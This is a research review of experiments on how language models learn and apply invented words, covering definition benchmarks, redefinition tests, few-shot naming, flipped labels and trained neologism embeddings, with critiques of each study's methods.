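The main objection to WinoDict, which Eisenschlos and colleagues raise, is that a model could use the definition to find the existing word it describes. It would recognise "to be scared of" as a definition of "fear", replace "plest" with "fear", and solve the familiar sentence.

A model that does this has still linked a label it had never seen to FEAR and used information it had already learned about the concept, such as the fact that people who fear violence may try to prevent it. But WinoDict can't show that the model has acquired a new concept, because every definition describes a concept that already has an English word.

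To address the objection that the models were using reverse lookup, Eisenschlos and colleagues wrote twenty more items whose meanings have no single English word. One came from Spanish "estrenar", to wear something for the first time, and another from German "Waldeinsamkeit". They replaced the foreign words with invented ones so that the models couldn't rely on having seen them. PaLM scored 76% with five examples, about as well as in the main test. From this, the researchers concluded that reverse lookup was an unlikely explanation.

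That conclusion is too strong for twenty items. If a model answers 15 of them correctly, the 95% confidence interval for its accuracy runs from about 53% to 89%. Eisenschlos and colleagues also don't report how models do on these items without the definitions, and some items hardly need a definition. In one, the speaker either loves or hates her new dress and "can't wait to" do something with it, so she probably loves it whatever the verb means.

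In better test items, substituting the nearest known word for the new one would give the wrong answer. For example, if Ana "estrened" a coat on Monday, can she estrene it again on Tuesday? A model that substitutes "wear" will answer yes, but by the definition the answer is no. Even the right answer would show only that the model can combine WEAR with FIRST TIME while the definition is in the prompt. The model could do this by substituting the whole defining phrase for the word, without forming a single representation of the new meaning.

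### New meanings in database queries

*MAGNIFICO* (Patel, Bhattamishra and colleagues, 2023) gave words meanings that were often too specific for a dictionary. Models had to turn questions about a database into SQL, the standard language for database queries. A prompt might define "overpaid" as having a salary above 30,000 and ask which overpaid employees joined before a certain date. The model's query then has to include that salary condition. Patel and colleagues ran each query and compared its output with that of the correct query, so they didn't have to judge whether an answer sounded right.

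The experiment used 24 meanings, 18 for single words and six for phrases. Each single-word meaning had three possible labels. A plausible label was an English word that suits the meaning, such as "overpaid". A foreign label was a random string of letters, and an adversarial label was an English word whose usual meaning conflicts with the new one.

Models differ in how well they write SQL, so Patel and colleagues also asked each question without a new term, stating the condition directly. If $a_{\text{base}}$ is the accuracy on these plain questions and $a_{\text{new}}$ the accuracy with the new term, then

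$$\text{relative performance} = \min\left(\frac{a_{\text{new}}}{a_{\text{base}}},\, 1\right) \times 100.$$

A model that answers 60% of the plain questions correctly and 54% of those with the new term scores 90. The measure isolates how much the new term lowers accuracy, but a weak model can score highly while getting most of the questions wrong.

Most of the 11 models did well when given a one-sentence description, and versions trained to follow instructions usually did better than the same models without that training. Models did worse the further the label's usual meaning was from the new one, so plausible labels were easiest and adversarial ones hardest. Part of the advantage of plausible labels may come from the labels themselves, since "overpaid" already suggests a high salary.

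Patel and colleagues then placed the description near the start of a conversation of at least 2,000 tokens. They tested eight of the meanings on two models: StarCoder, a model for programming, and OpenAI's GPT-3.5 Turbo. The relative performance was as follows.

| Where the description appeared | GPT-3.5, plausible label | GPT-3.5, foreign label | StarCoder, plausible label | StarCoder, foreign label |
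|---|---|---|---|---|
| Next to the question | 91.5 | 86.0 | 79.4 | 80.7 |
| In a long conversation | 84.9 | 87.6 | 68.9 | 80.6 |

The conversation lowered the scores for familiar words but not for random strings. Patel and colleagues suggest that an ordinary word attracts less attention in a long conversation, so its special meaning is easier to miss.

All the models did worse when a question contained two new terms, and all except GPT-3.5 and StarCoder mostly failed. Success with one new term at a time is therefore weak evidence that a model can combine new terms as freely as ordinary words.

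Many of these meanings have no one-word equivalent, which rules out the simplest form of reverse lookup. But the model can still copy "salary above 30,000" from the description into the query whenever the label appears. Like the item about the coat, MAGNIFICo tests whether a model can apply a definition, but does not show whether it has a new concept.

### Giving a known word a new meaning

If the prompt defines "cat" as a kind of umbrella, the model has to ignore the concept that "cat" normally stands for as well as find the new one. A wrong answer is then harder to interpret, because the model may have understood the definition but still used the usual meaning. The need to ignore the old concept may be why WinoDict found lower scores for known words with new meanings than for invented words, by three points on the Winograd items and eight on the WinoGrande items.

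In earlier models, the tendency to keep using a word's old meaning grew with size. One task in *Inverse Scaling* (2023) redefined symbols and words, for example by setting π to 462, and offered one answer that followed the new meaning and one that followed the old. Every model family did better than chance at its smallest size, but over half were at or below chance at their largest. *The Larger They Are, the Harder They Fail* (2023) describes a similar result for Python. When a program swapped the names of two standard functions, larger models more often continued it using the names' original meanings.

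The best current models have largely stopped using a word's usual meaning when the prompt redefines it. Wu and Xiao (2026), in *When Local Definitions Are Missing*, reused 1,244 redefinition items from *Inverse Scaling*. OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra followed the new meaning on 99.8% of them and GPT-5.6 Terra on 95.0%. When Wu and Xiao removed the redefinitions as a control, both models returned to the usual meaning on about 98% of the items. DeepSeek V4.1 Flash followed the new meaning on only 63.0% of the redefinition items.

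A definition can also lose its effect later in the prompt. In *Lexical Redefinition Reveals Context-Sensitive Instruction Following*, Goworek and Dubossarsky (2026) studied this in Qwen2.5-14B with 870 ordered pairs of words. In one case, they told the model to interpret "letter" as "mouse" and had it complete a sentence about a cat chasing something tiny and gray. Averaged over all the pairs, the redefinition raised the probability of the redefined word (here "letter") from 0% to 59% and lowered that of the ordinary word (here "mouse") from 18% to 2%. But if an ordinary sentence about a mouse eating crumbs came between the definition and the sentence to complete, the model again gave "mouse" the higher probability. Sentences like this had almost no effect when there was no redefinition.

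Goworek and Dubossarsky conclude that the model weighs the definition against later usage instead of applying it as a fixed rule. This is less surprising given their instruction, which defines how to read "letter" but doesn't forbid writing "mouse". A sentence that uses "mouse" normally is reasonable evidence that the word is still available. Asking what a sentence containing "letter" means would test the definition more directly.

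A model may use an invented word less often if the concept already has a name. *Would you still call this Dax?* (2026) gave models that process both images and text new names for objects. The models used the new names least for objects that already had familiar ones. A model that keeps writing "cat" after being told that "plest" means CAT may therefore have understood the definition.

### Invented words in current models

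No published study appears to have run WinoDict or MAGNIFICo on models from 2025 or 2026, so it's unknown how much of those particular gaps remains. Wu and Xiao provide the closest recent evidence. They created a vocabulary for an imaginary trading desk and an imaginary restaurant group, with three kinds of term, and wrote multiple-choice questions with four options. Without definitions, the models gave the following percentages of wrong answers on the 456 questions that both answered:

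| Kind of term | DeepSeek V4 Flash | GPT-6 Astra |
|---|---|---|
| Common word with a new meaning | 44.2 | 36.5 |
| Invented word | 25.3 | 12.7 |
| Common word with its usual meaning | 14.8 | 4.2 |

GPT-6 Astra answered 87% of the questions about invented words correctly without a definition, whereas guessing would get 25% right. It presumably used the passage around the word or the wording of the options. By the standard of WinoDict's control, these questions reveal too much about their answers. A high score with the definition would therefore be weak evidence by itself, and only the improvement over the score without it is informative.

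A short explanation of the term, drafted by a model from the source, reduced the overall error rate from 28.5% to 2.9% for DeepSeek and from 18.2% to 1.8% for GPT-6 Astra. Wu and Xiao also tested whether the content of the explanation mattered, using a larger set of 761 questions. The original definition raised DeepSeek's accuracy from 69.9% to 96.6%, while an explanation DeepSeek wrote without seeing the source raised it only to 70.8%.

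With the original definitions, DeepSeek made only 26 errors on the 761 questions, 461 of which concerned common words with new meanings. Even if all 26 errors were on those 461 questions, it answered 94% of them correctly, compared with 63% of the *Inverse Scaling* items. The version tested on the *Inverse Scaling* items was slightly newer, so the lower score probably isn't due to a weaker model. A model may more readily use a special sense of a trading term than a value of π that contradicts a known fact.

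Applying definitions from real documents is still harder. When Wu and Xiao gave GPT-5.6 Terra the definitions from commercial contracts, its accuracy rose only from 78.7% to 84.0%. With the definitions, it corrected 163 wrong answers but got 83 questions wrong that it had answered correctly without them. Not all of the remaining errors are failures to apply a definition, because some definitions refer to other parts of the contract, which the model didn't see, and some of the questions were faulty.

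Other recent tests are smaller or narrower. *Dancing with Deer* (2025) defined ten invented idioms, such as "to wink at Pringles", and reports that GPT-4o interpreted all of them correctly in new sentences. Kim and colleagues asked models how Korean neologisms had been formed, for example by keeping one syllable from each of several words. Providing a definition raised GPT-5.6 Sol's accuracy from 67.3% to 82.7% for words newer than its training data, but only from 79.5% to 82.3% for older ones. Kim and colleagues suggest that the models stick to their earlier analysis of familiar words. A simpler explanation is that a definition adds little when the model already knows the word.

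Knowing what a word means also doesn't guarantee knowing how to use it. English speakers say that a man is asleep but avoid "the asleep man", and they extend this restriction to invented adjectives of the same type. *Linguistic Productivity in Large Language Models* (2026) found that models, including GPT-5.4, could work out the meaning of invented words from context but didn't extend the restriction to invented adjectives. The models may not have recognised that these adjectives were of that type.

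## Teaching a new word by examples alone

A model given a definition of a new term can answer some questions by copying or paraphrasing it. In few-shot naming, the model gets only examples and has to work out what the labeled items have in common. The researcher lists some items with an invented label and some without it, then asks about items that weren't on the list. For example, a prompt might mark "sparrow" and "pigeon" as plests and "salmon" and "trout" as not plests, then ask about "robin".

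### How many examples a known concept needs

If the model already has the concept BIRD, a few examples should be enough to teach it a new word for birds, because it only has to recognise that the examples fit the concept. An arbitrary group of animals matches no existing concept, so the model would have to learn its members one by one. Researchers can therefore compare how quickly a model learns a word for a natural category and a word for an arbitrary group of the same size.

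A model could learn a new word from far fewer labels if it chooses only among familiar groupings. There are about 138 billion ways to choose 20 words out of 40, and a yes-or-no label can at best halve the possibilities, so identifying an arbitrary group takes at least 37 labels. If there are only 20 familiar groupings to choose from, such as birds, pets or large animals, five labels can be enough.

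The following example is invented. A list contains the names of 20 birds and 20 fish. A simple learner considers 20 concepts, one of which is BIRD, and each wrong concept has an even chance of agreeing with any label. After $n$ labelled words, a wrong concept still fits all of them with probability $q = 2^{-n}$. If the learner chooses at random among the concepts that fit, it chooses BIRD with probability

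$$P = \frac{1-(1-q)^{20}}{20q}.$$

A wrong concept still gives the right answer for half of the new words, so the learner's accuracy is $(1+P)/2$. In the scrambled version, the plests are ten birds and ten fish chosen at random, and the learner can only guess about new words.

| Labelled words | Birds, new words | Scrambled, new words | Scrambled, all 40 words |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 plest, 1 other | 60% | 50% | 52.5% |
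| 4 plests, 4 others | 98% | 50% | 60% |
| 16 plests, 16 others | 100% | 50% | 90% |

The last column assumes that the learner remembers every labelled word and guesses the rest.

Any learner averages 50% on new words in the scrambled category, because nothing about a new word reveals its group. The category is therefore useful mainly as a check for leaks. If a model scores well above 50%, something in the prompt, perhaps the order of the items, must be revealing the answers.

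To measure how much an existing concept helps, the researcher needs a scrambled category, with a rule that the model could learn but probably has no concept for. For example, the plests could be birds whose names start with A to M and fish whose names start with N to Z. The researcher can compare how many examples the model needs to reach, say, 90% accuracy on this category and on one that matches an existing concept.

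Even then, the model may learn the natural category quickly from spelling, since many fish have names that end in "fish". Giving the examples in English and testing with French names such as "moineau" (sparrow) would make this less likely. It would also test whether the model attaches the new label to a concept that both languages share.

### Examples that fit several concepts

A few examples rarely determine a single concept. If the plests are a sparrow, a pigeon and a swallow, and the other items are a salmon, a dog and a spoon, "plest" could mean BIRD or FLYING ANIMAL. Some test words can't distinguish the two:

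| Test word | Is it a plest if "plest" means BIRD? | Is it a plest if "plest" means FLYING ANIMAL? |
|---|---|---|
| robin | yes | yes |
| trout | no | no |
| penguin | yes | no |
| bat | no | yes |

A model tested only on words like "robin" and "trout" would get a perfect score with either meaning. On all four words, a model that had learned FLYING ANIMAL would score 50% against the intended meaning. It would seem to be guessing, even though it had applied a concept consistently. The researcher should therefore score the answers against each plausible concept, or add an example that rules one out, such as a bat marked as not a plest.

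### Remapped colours and directions

In *Mapping Language Models to Grounded Conceptual Spaces*, Patel and Pavlick (2022) compared a structured mapping of words to meanings with a scrambled one. They used real words but could change what each one stood for. For colours, the prompt paired names with codes for the amounts of red, green and blue, such as (255, 0, 0) for "red". For directions, it paired names with small grids of zeros containing a single 1. A 1 in the top right corner stood for "northeast".

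GPT-3's training text could have included such pairs, because tables of colour codes are common on the web. Patel and Pavlick therefore tested it in three "worlds". The original world used the true codes. In the rotated world, they rotated the whole colour space, so that "red" had another colour's code but the distances between colours stayed the same. In the random world, they assigned the names to the codes at random.

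The colour test used 367 named colours. Each prompt contained the six primary and secondary colours and 57 others from one region, such as shades of red. GPT-3 then had to name colours outside that region. In a similar test, the prompt contained "north", "east" and "northeast", and GPT-3 had to name southern and western directions. The table gives the percentage of cases in which one of GPT-3's three most probable answers was right.

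| Type of word | Original world | Rotated world | Random world |
|---|---|---|---|
| Colours | 34 | 36 | 13 |
| Compass directions | 60 | 61 | 9 |
| Spatial terms such as "left" | 64 | 65 | 21 |

GPT-3 did as well in the rotated world as in the original, so it wasn't just recalling memorised codes. When the prompt contained only a code, GPT-3 named the colour correctly just 7.3% of the time. The largest GPT-2 model (1.5 billion parameters) scored 19%, 18% and 16% on the colours, so its results barely depended on the structure.

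These scores allow three attempts, which makes them look better than they are. Three different random guesses among eight directions would include the right one 37.5% of the time, but Patel and Pavlick list the same 13% baseline for three attempts as for one. With one attempt, GPT-3 named 30% of the directions and 23% of the colours correctly in the original world. The paper's text gives its colour score as over 40%, but that matches an easier test in which the examples came from the whole colour space.

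Copying the nearest example could also explain the gap between the rotated and random worlds. Patel and Pavlick counted an answer as correct if it was part of the right name, so "blue" was correct for "dark blue", and every prompt contained "blue". A model that gave each code the name of the most similar code in the prompt would often be right. Rotation preserves similarity, so this strategy would work as well in the rotated world as in the unrotated one, but fail in the random one.

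Exact matching removes this possibility, because the full names of the test colours weren't in the prompt. By this measure, GPT-3 scored 26% in the original world, 25% in the rotated one and 10% in the random one. It must therefore have used what it knew about how colours such as "navy blue" relate to the ones in the prompt. The 10% is puzzling, because three random guesses from about 300 unused names should be right only about 1% of the time. Whatever raised that score may have raised the other two as well, but they would still be about 15 points higher than the random world's score.

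When a model is shown a few labelled examples of an invented word and asked to label new items, the control is a rule that gives each new item the label of the most similar example. The model's answers are evidence of a concept only if it does better than this rule.

The experiment shows that GPT-3 could apply relations it had learned from text to a new set of codes. The random world doesn't show how hard an arbitrary mapping is to learn, because no learner could work out the name of an unseen code there.

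### Random and flipped labels

In the rotated world, GPT-3 had to use "red" for a code that wasn't red, and its accuracy didn't drop. This may be because it knew few of the true codes. Labels such as "positive" and "negative" have much stronger prior meanings, and a model that labels film reviews correctly may be relying on those meanings more than on the examples.

A 2022 study by Min and colleagues, cited in Liu's *In-Context Fixation* (2026), found that giving the examples random labels barely reduced accuracy. This suggests that the models used the examples mainly to recognise the task. But the effect depends on the number of labels, since random labels are correct half the time when there are two options and only a quarter of the time when there are four. When Liu had three models sort descriptions into dogs, cats, birds and fish, random labels reduced accuracy from 78–92% to 45–73%.

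An invented label such as "plest" has no prior meaning, so randomly reassigning it among the examples should reduce accuracy to chance. If it doesn't, the model is getting the answers from something else in the prompt.

Flipping the labels is a stricter test. Positive reviews in the examples are labeled "negative" and vice versa, and the correct label for a new review is flipped too. *Semantic Anchors in In-Context Learning* (Krishna Kumar, 2025) reports that Wei and colleagues found in 2023 that models of GPT-3's size can eventually learn flipped labels, but smaller ones can't.

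Krishna Kumar repeated the test with eight open models of 1 to 12 billion parameters, giving them up to eight examples. He reports the following percentages for Llama 3.1 8B with eight flipped examples:

| Task | Correct with no examples | Correct by the usual meaning, after flipping | Correct by the flipped meaning |
|---|---|---|---|
| Sentiment of film reviews (SST-2) | 90.4 | 47.4 | 52.6 |
| Sentiment of longer film reviews (IMDB) | 92.4 | 48.4 | 51.6 |
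| Whether one sentence follows from another (MNLI) | 60.9 | 58.9 | 27.0 |
| Topic of a news item (AG News) | 76.0 | 43.9 | 20.8 |

On the reviews, the examples almost completely removed the model's preference for the usual meaning, and its answers were split about evenly between that meaning and the flipped one. On the last two tasks, which have three and four labels, it followed the flipped meaning much less often.

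Krishna Kumar concludes that small models can't override the meanings of labels, and emphasises that his "semantic override rate" was exactly zero. But he defines this rate as the share of answers that match both the true label and the flipped one. These labels always differ, so the rate would be zero for any model, even one that followed the flipped labels perfectly.

The evidence for a hard limit is weaker than he suggests. On the reviews, one flipped example reduced accuracy by 5 to 10 points and eight reduced it by more than 40, so the model was still moving towards the flipped meaning when the test stopped. The prompts also continued to ask for the sentiment of each review, so the instruction to use the labels normally conflicted with the flipped examples.

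*Understanding In-Context Learning Beyond Transformers* (2025) reports the opposite, that all the models it tested could learn flipped labels from examples, including models with about 1.2 billion parameters that don't use the standard transformer design. The two papers may disagree less than it seems, because this one measures how much accuracy improves with examples. By that standard, Krishna Kumar's Llama model also learned. With no examples, it would have agreed with the flipped labels on only about 10% of the SST-2 reviews, and with eight it agreed on 53%.

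Replacing "positive" and "negative" with two invented words would help test whether the words' old meanings interfere with learning. If a model learned the invented labels from eight examples but not the flipped ones, the old meanings would be the obstacle. If it learned neither, it would have a more general difficulty learning from examples. Krishna Kumar leaves arbitrary labels to future work.

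### When the examples favour one label

A model can also produce a new label because it is common in the prompt. Liu tested this with six models of 0.8 to 8 billion parameters. Each prompt had eight examples, such as "barks, fetches sticks: dog", followed by a new description of a dog. When the examples used "dog" and "cat" equally often, the models preferred "dog" to "cat" in 51% to 86% of cases. When all eight examples used "cat", the models preferred "dog" in at most 12% of cases.

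The last example had a particularly strong influence. Adding one correct example raised accuracy from 0% to 100% when it came last but had no effect when it came first. In Qwen3 8B, a single "dog" among the eight labels raised accuracy from 0% to 42%.

A prompt that lists only plests is therefore a poor test, because a model that calls a robin a plest might call a spoon one too. The prompt should include as many non-plests as plests, preferably with an invented label of their own, and the researcher should vary the order of the examples.

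Researchers can also measure how probable each label is after an empty input such as "N/A", and correct the model's answers accordingly. In Liu's test with dogs and cats, this correction still left a 40-point gap between prompts with one label and prompts with both, so it can't replace balanced examples.

Liu also labelled the examples with nonsense words drawn from "foo", "bar", "vex", "nit" and "orb". In the four models he tested, these five words together received 42% to 67% of the probability, and "dog" received less than 0.2%. He concludes that models treat the labels in the examples as a complete list of possible answers, and that copying from this list overrides the meaning of the description.

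The low probability of "dog" is weak evidence for the second part, because nothing in such a prompt suggests that "dog" is an acceptable answer. Liu's test with four animals shows that models don't always keep to the list. When none of the examples had the label "dog", Llama 3.2 1B and Qwen3 8B still chose it for 44% and 46% of the dogs, although the smallest model, Pythia 1B, did so for only 1%.

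Still, models favour the labels they have been shown, which can make them appear to lack a concept. Patel and Pavlick found that GPT-3 mostly failed to name directions such as "northeast" when the prompt contained only "north", "south", "east" and "west". Even with three attempts, it was right 23% of the time, compared with 17% in the random world. It did much better when the examples included some compound directions. GPT-3 may have been able to combine NORTH and EAST but had no indication that two-part answers were allowed.

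Liu looked for such hidden knowledge by applying the logit lens to Llama 3.2 1B. Even when all the examples had the label "cat", the middle layers favoured "dog" for nearly all the descriptions of dogs, and the later layers reversed this. However, he scored only descriptions of dogs, so the result would look the same if the middle layers favoured "dog" for any description. The test needs descriptions of cats as well.

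### New names for familiar objects

Children tend to assume that each object has only one name, an assumption psychologists call mutual exclusivity. If someone shows them a cup and an unfamiliar gadget and asks for "the dax", they pick the gadget.

*Would you still call this Dax?* tested five models that process images and text, including GPT-4o mini and Gemini 2.5 Flash. The researchers generated pictures of 90 objects. Thirty were familiar, such as a chair, thirty were made from familiar parts or textures, such as a cross between a boar and a toaster, and thirty were entirely new. Each object received an invented name, such as "blomwich" for the chair.

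The researchers also made increasingly altered versions of each picture, up to 20 per type of alteration. Some alterations deformed the object's shape or added or removed parts, and others changed its colour, texture or background. This produced 19,176 images.

In the naming test, the model saw the original object with its invented name and four similar-looking pictures with one-word captions. It then had to complete the caption of an altered version of the object. The models used the invented names least for familiar objects, more for composed ones, and most for entirely new ones. GPT-4o mini preferred familiar names especially strongly, while Gemini used the invented names most.

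This resembles mutual exclusivity, but there are simpler explanations. The prompt asked for the word that best described the picture, and "chair" is a good answer for a picture of a chair. If the captions on the other four pictures were ordinary names, they also made the model more likely to answer with one. Qwen2-VL 7B used the invented names 6% to 10% more when those four pictures were random or only similar in colour.

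*MEBench* (Thai, Stojanov and colleagues, 2025) tested mutual exclusivity more directly by asking models to find "the dax" in a picture. The models showed only a weak tendency to choose the unfamiliar object. The two results are compatible if models mostly keep to familiar names out of habit, without inferring that a new word must refer to a new object.

A second test in the dax study measured whether models would accept a name, separately from whether they would use it. The model saw the original picture with its invented name and an altered version, and rated from 1 to 7 whether both could have that name. Thirty people made a total of 2,400 of the same judgments. People and models largely agreed on which alterations mattered. Adding or removing parts lowered the ratings most, followed by deforming the shape, while changing the colour had little effect. Across all conditions, the models'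 ratings correlated with the human ratings at between 0.74 for Idefics3 8B and 0.92 for GPT-4o mini.

But the models accepted the names too readily. Halfway through the series of missing parts or deformed shapes, the average human rating had fallen below 3, while most models still gave between 4 and 6. When the researchers showed Qwen2-VL pairs of unrelated objects, it gave 30% of them a rating of 6. The human participants also saw some unrelated pairs, as attention checks, and rejected them all.

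The naming results and the ratings correlated at only 0.29 for GPT-4o mini, compared with 0.86 for Gemini. A model can therefore accept a name it rarely uses, so a naming test alone would underestimate what it has learned. But ratings alone would overestimate it, because Qwen2-VL often accepted the same name for unrelated objects.

By the last level of alteration, people also rated new objects two points lower than familiar ones. People can still recognize a chair with missing parts as a chair, but they can judge an unknown object only by its appearance. The models' ratings hardly differed between the two kinds of object, and the researchers suggest that the models mainly tracked visual similarity. If so, a model that accepts "blomwich" for an altered chair may not have attached the word to its concept CHAIR.

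A different chair would test this better than an altered picture of the same one. The prompt could name a chair "blomwich" and a clock "dax", then show a new chair and a new clock and ask which is the blomwich. Both objects already have familiar names, so neither avoiding renamed objects nor tending to agree would favour either answer. The new chair should look less like the original chair than the new clock does, for example in colour and material, so that a model matching those features would choose the clock.

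## Training an embedding for a new word in a frozen model

When a model fails to learn a new word from examples in the prompt, it may only have failed to work out what the examples have in common. Researchers can bypass that step by adding the word to the vocabulary as a single new token, freezing the rest of the model, and training only the new token's embedding, the vector that represents it before the first layer. If using the trained word in a prompt makes the model give short answers, for example, the unchanged network must already have been able to produce them and only lacked the right input vector.

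Earlier methods did something similar for simple models that were mainly a table of word vectors. Nonce2Vec (Herbelot and Baroni, 2017) started a new word at the sum of its surrounding words' vectors, then adjusted that one vector in large steps. The à la carte method (Khodak et al., 2018) averaged the surrounding words' vectors and applied a linear map fitted on words with known vectors.

Hewitt, Geirhos and Kim (2025), in *We Can't Understand AI Using our Existing Vocabulary*, proposed the idea for large language models. They argue that people and models divide the world into different concepts, so existing words may be misleading. Someone who finds a "sentiment" signal inside a model tends to assume it matches the human concept, and a new word avoids that assumption. A new word can also appear anywhere in a sentence, unlike a soft prompt, which is a set of trained vectors placed in front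 of every input. When users leave the new word out, the model behaves exactly as it did before.

In an early trial, researchers asked Google's Gemma to guess a number from 1 to 9. It nearly always chose 5 or 7, so 100 guesses had only about a 20% chance of including a randomly chosen number. Adding a new word trained to make answers more varied raised that chance substantially. The researchers trained another word on answers that Gemma itself had rated highly. When they asked for "extremely [new word]" answers, Gemma rated the results 3.8 out of 5 on average, compared with 3.2 when they asked for "extremely not [new word]" answers.

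### The training procedure

*Neologism Learning for Controllability and Self-Verbalization* (Hewitt, Tafjord and colleagues, 2025) tested the method more thoroughly on Gemma-3-4B-IT, an instruction-following version of Gemma with 4 billion parameters. Its seven simple concepts were long answers, short answers, single-sentence answers, frequent use of the word "like", flattery, refusals and wrong answers.

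For each concept, they took 700 questions from LIMA, a varied collection of instructions, and had a stronger model answer each one three times. For "~short", they told that model to be as concise as possible. They then replaced this instruction with a sentence containing the new word, as in "How do I get promoted? Give me a ~short answer." The model receives "~short" as a single token, so the spelling only helps human readers. The embedding started as a copy of the one for "accurate" or "single", which they considered neutral.

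Each of the 2,100 examples also had a rejected answer, which showed the model's usual behaviour. For an answer $y$ to a prompt $x$, let

$$\Delta(y) = \log p_{\theta}(y \mid x) - \log p_{\theta_0}(y \mid x)$$

be the amount by which training has raised the answer's log probability. With $y_c$ for the chosen answer and $y_r$ for the rejected one, training adjusts the embedding to minimise

$$-\log\sigma\big(\beta[\Delta(y_c)-\Delta(y_r)]\big) - \log\sigma\big(\beta\,\Delta(y_c)\big),$$

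where $\sigma(z) = 1/(1+e^{-z})$ and $\beta$ is a fixed constant. The first term rewards raising the chosen answer more than the rejected one. By itself, it would also be low if both answers became less probable and the rejected one fell further, so the second term rewards raising the chosen answer itself. Hewitt and colleagues print a plus sign in the first term where the formula needs a minus, apparently by mistake. The version here follows Park, Ramamurthi and Terry (2025), in *Neologism Learning as a Parameter-Efficient Alternative to Fine-Tuning for Model Steering*, who repeated the method on another model.

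### How much of the gap the new word closes

Hewitt and colleagues tested each word on 100 new questions. They compared the result with Gemma's normal answers and with the training data:

$$\text{gap closed} = \frac{\text{score with the new word} - \text{baseline score}}{\text{training-data score} - \text{baseline score}}$$

Gemma's normal answers averaged 787 words and the short training answers averaged 90, a gap of 697 words. With the new word, Gemma's answers averaged 54 words, which closed 105% of the gap.

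| Concept | Measure | Baseline | Training data | With new word | Gap closed |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Long answers | words | 778 | 1,512 | 1,046 | 36% |
| Short answers | words | 787 | 90 | 54 | 105% |
| Single sentence | sentences | 42.9 | 1.2 | 1.9 | 98% |
| Use of "like" | % of words | 0.3 | 9.0 | 9.3 | 103% |
| Flattery | rating, 1–10 | 1.6 | 8.5 | 8.7 | 103% |
| Refusal | rating, 1–10 | 1.3 | 9.1 | 8.7 | 95% |
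| Wrong answers | rating, 1–10 | 1.3 | 7.6 | 7.8 | 103% |

The average is 92%. A score above 100% means the model went beyond the training data, which isn't necessarily an improvement. The word counts also don't show whether the short answers were good. To check this for Mistral 7B, Park and colleagues had another model rate the answers' accuracy and relevance. The median rating was 9 out of 10 with or without the new words.

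A new word trained to mean short answers closed 95.5% of the gap, and one for answers suitable for children closed 69.2%. Each word had only 4,096 trainable numbers. But giving Mistral the English instructions that produced the training data closed 94.8% of the gap for short answers and 85.7% for answers suitable for children, so the trained words had no clear advantage for concepts that are easy to describe.

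Hewitt and colleagues also trained new words for five concepts from AxBench, a benchmark for steering models. The concepts were references to islands, payments, streams and images, and forms of the word "write". With the word for islands, an answer about promotion might mention being cut off from "the promotion mainland". A judge model scored each answer from 0 to 2 on concept, fluency and relevance, and the overall score was the harmonic mean of the three. Average scores ranged from 1.54 to 1.91 with the new words, compared with 1.72 to 1.92 when the prompt described the concept and at most 0.4 with neither. Gemma itself generated the training answers here, so the network was certainly able to produce them. For four of the five concepts, a single vector replaced the description with little or no loss.

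### The weak result for long answers

Long answers were the exception among the simple concepts, with only 36% of the gap closed. The reason may be that Gemma does not write much longer answers to such questions, rather than a problem with the embedding. A detailed English instruction to write at great length produced answers of 1,061 words, hardly more than the 1,046 produced with the new word. Giving Gemma the instruction used for the training data, "Be as verbose as possible," would test this explanation.

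An embedding can also fail because of how it was trained. When Hewitt and colleagues trained the words only to make the chosen answers more probable, without using the rejected ones, the average fell from 92% to 70%. The word for using "like" closed 30% of the gap instead of 103%, in the same network. A successful embedding therefore shows that a frozen model can produce a behaviour, but the model may still be capable of it when an embedding fails.

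### Combining and negating new words

If "~flattery" works like an ordinary word, the model should understand it in sentences that the training didn't contain, and next to "not" or another new word. Hewitt and colleagues first trained each word in a single sentence, "Give me a ~flattery answer." They then trained new versions on ten positive and six negative sentence forms, generally for about ten times as many steps. For the negative forms, they exchanged the chosen and rejected answers. These are the average scores for five of the concepts, in percent:

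| Test prompt | One training sentence | Sixteen sentences | Sixteen, with a penalty on vector length |
|---|---|---|---|
| Original sentence | 101 | 94 | 106 |
| One new word, several sentences | 75 | 96 | 105 |
| One new word, negated | 76 | 89 | 91 |
| Two new words | 52 | 76 | 54 |
| Two new words, one negated | 80 | 76 | 89 |

The score for a negated word is 100 minus the share of the gap closed, so a model that ignored "Give me a not ~flattery answer" altogether would score 100. The score of 76 means that the negated words still moved the answers about a quarter of the way towards the unwanted behaviour. A better test of negation would use a concept with an opposite and check whether "not ~short" makes answers longer than normal.

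When the researchers had trained the words on a single sentence, using two together worked much less well than using one. Similarly, when Park and colleagues used both of their words in one prompt, the share of the gap closed fell from 95.5% to 84.5% for short answers and from 69.2% to 23.4% for answers suitable for children.

Training new words jointly can help a model use them together. Hewitt and colleagues trained three words together, for short answers, answers with more numbers, and answers that were more probable than a reference answer according to a Gemini model. They compared these words with five examples in the prompt. When they asked for all three properties at once, the harmonic mean of the success rates was 0.48 with the new words and 0.39 with the examples. But the training data included answers with two or all three of the properties, so the result doesn't show that the model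 can combine words it has learned separately.

### Ten examples in the prompt

Hewitt and colleagues also defined five of the words through examples alone. They gave the model a prompt containing ten questions with accepted and rejected answers and told it to study them. Gemma closed 46% of the gap on average, compared with about 100% for the trained embeddings. It did worst on the words for using "like" (13%) and for flattery (30%). With the same kind of prompt, the larger Gemini 2.5 Flash closed 96% and Gemini 2.5 Pro closed 86%.

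Gemma could therefore produce flattery on request but mostly failed to infer from ten examples that "~foo" meant flattery. So a small model's failure at few-shot naming is weak evidence that it lacks the concept, since it may have failed only to learn the label from the examples.

The comparison isn't entirely fair, because the embeddings were trained on 2,100 examples and the prompt contained only ten. Training an embedding on the same ten would show how much of the difference comes from the amount of data. In the experiment with three jointly trained words, examples worked better for short answers, with five examples producing them 92% of the time and the trained word 74%. The two Gemini models also closed only about 40% of the gap for wrong answers, less than Gemma's 49%. They surely have the concept of a wrong answer, so a low score can also reflect a tendency to avoid giving one.

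### Asking the model what the word means

The training data contains no definitions of the new words, but researchers can still ask the model what they mean. Hewitt and colleagues call the model's answer a self-verbalization. In one version, they asked for synonyms. In another, they used twelve requests, such as asking the model to describe "~short" responses or to write an instruction that would produce them. They wrote the first few words of each reply so that the model would address the question.

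Plug-in evaluation tests a self-verbalization by replacing the new word with the model's description of it and measuring whether the description has the same effect. For instance, if Gemma gives "exact" as a synonym for "~short", the prompt becomes "Give me an exact answer." For the longer descriptions, Gemini 2.5 Flash first condensed Gemma's replies into a single instruction.

On average, these instructions closed 83% of the gap, compared with 92% for the new words themselves. The most common synonym closed 25% and the best one 39%. Intuitive synonyms did not always work. For long answers, Gemma generated the synonym "detailed", but asking for a detailed answer made its answers slightly shorter than normal.

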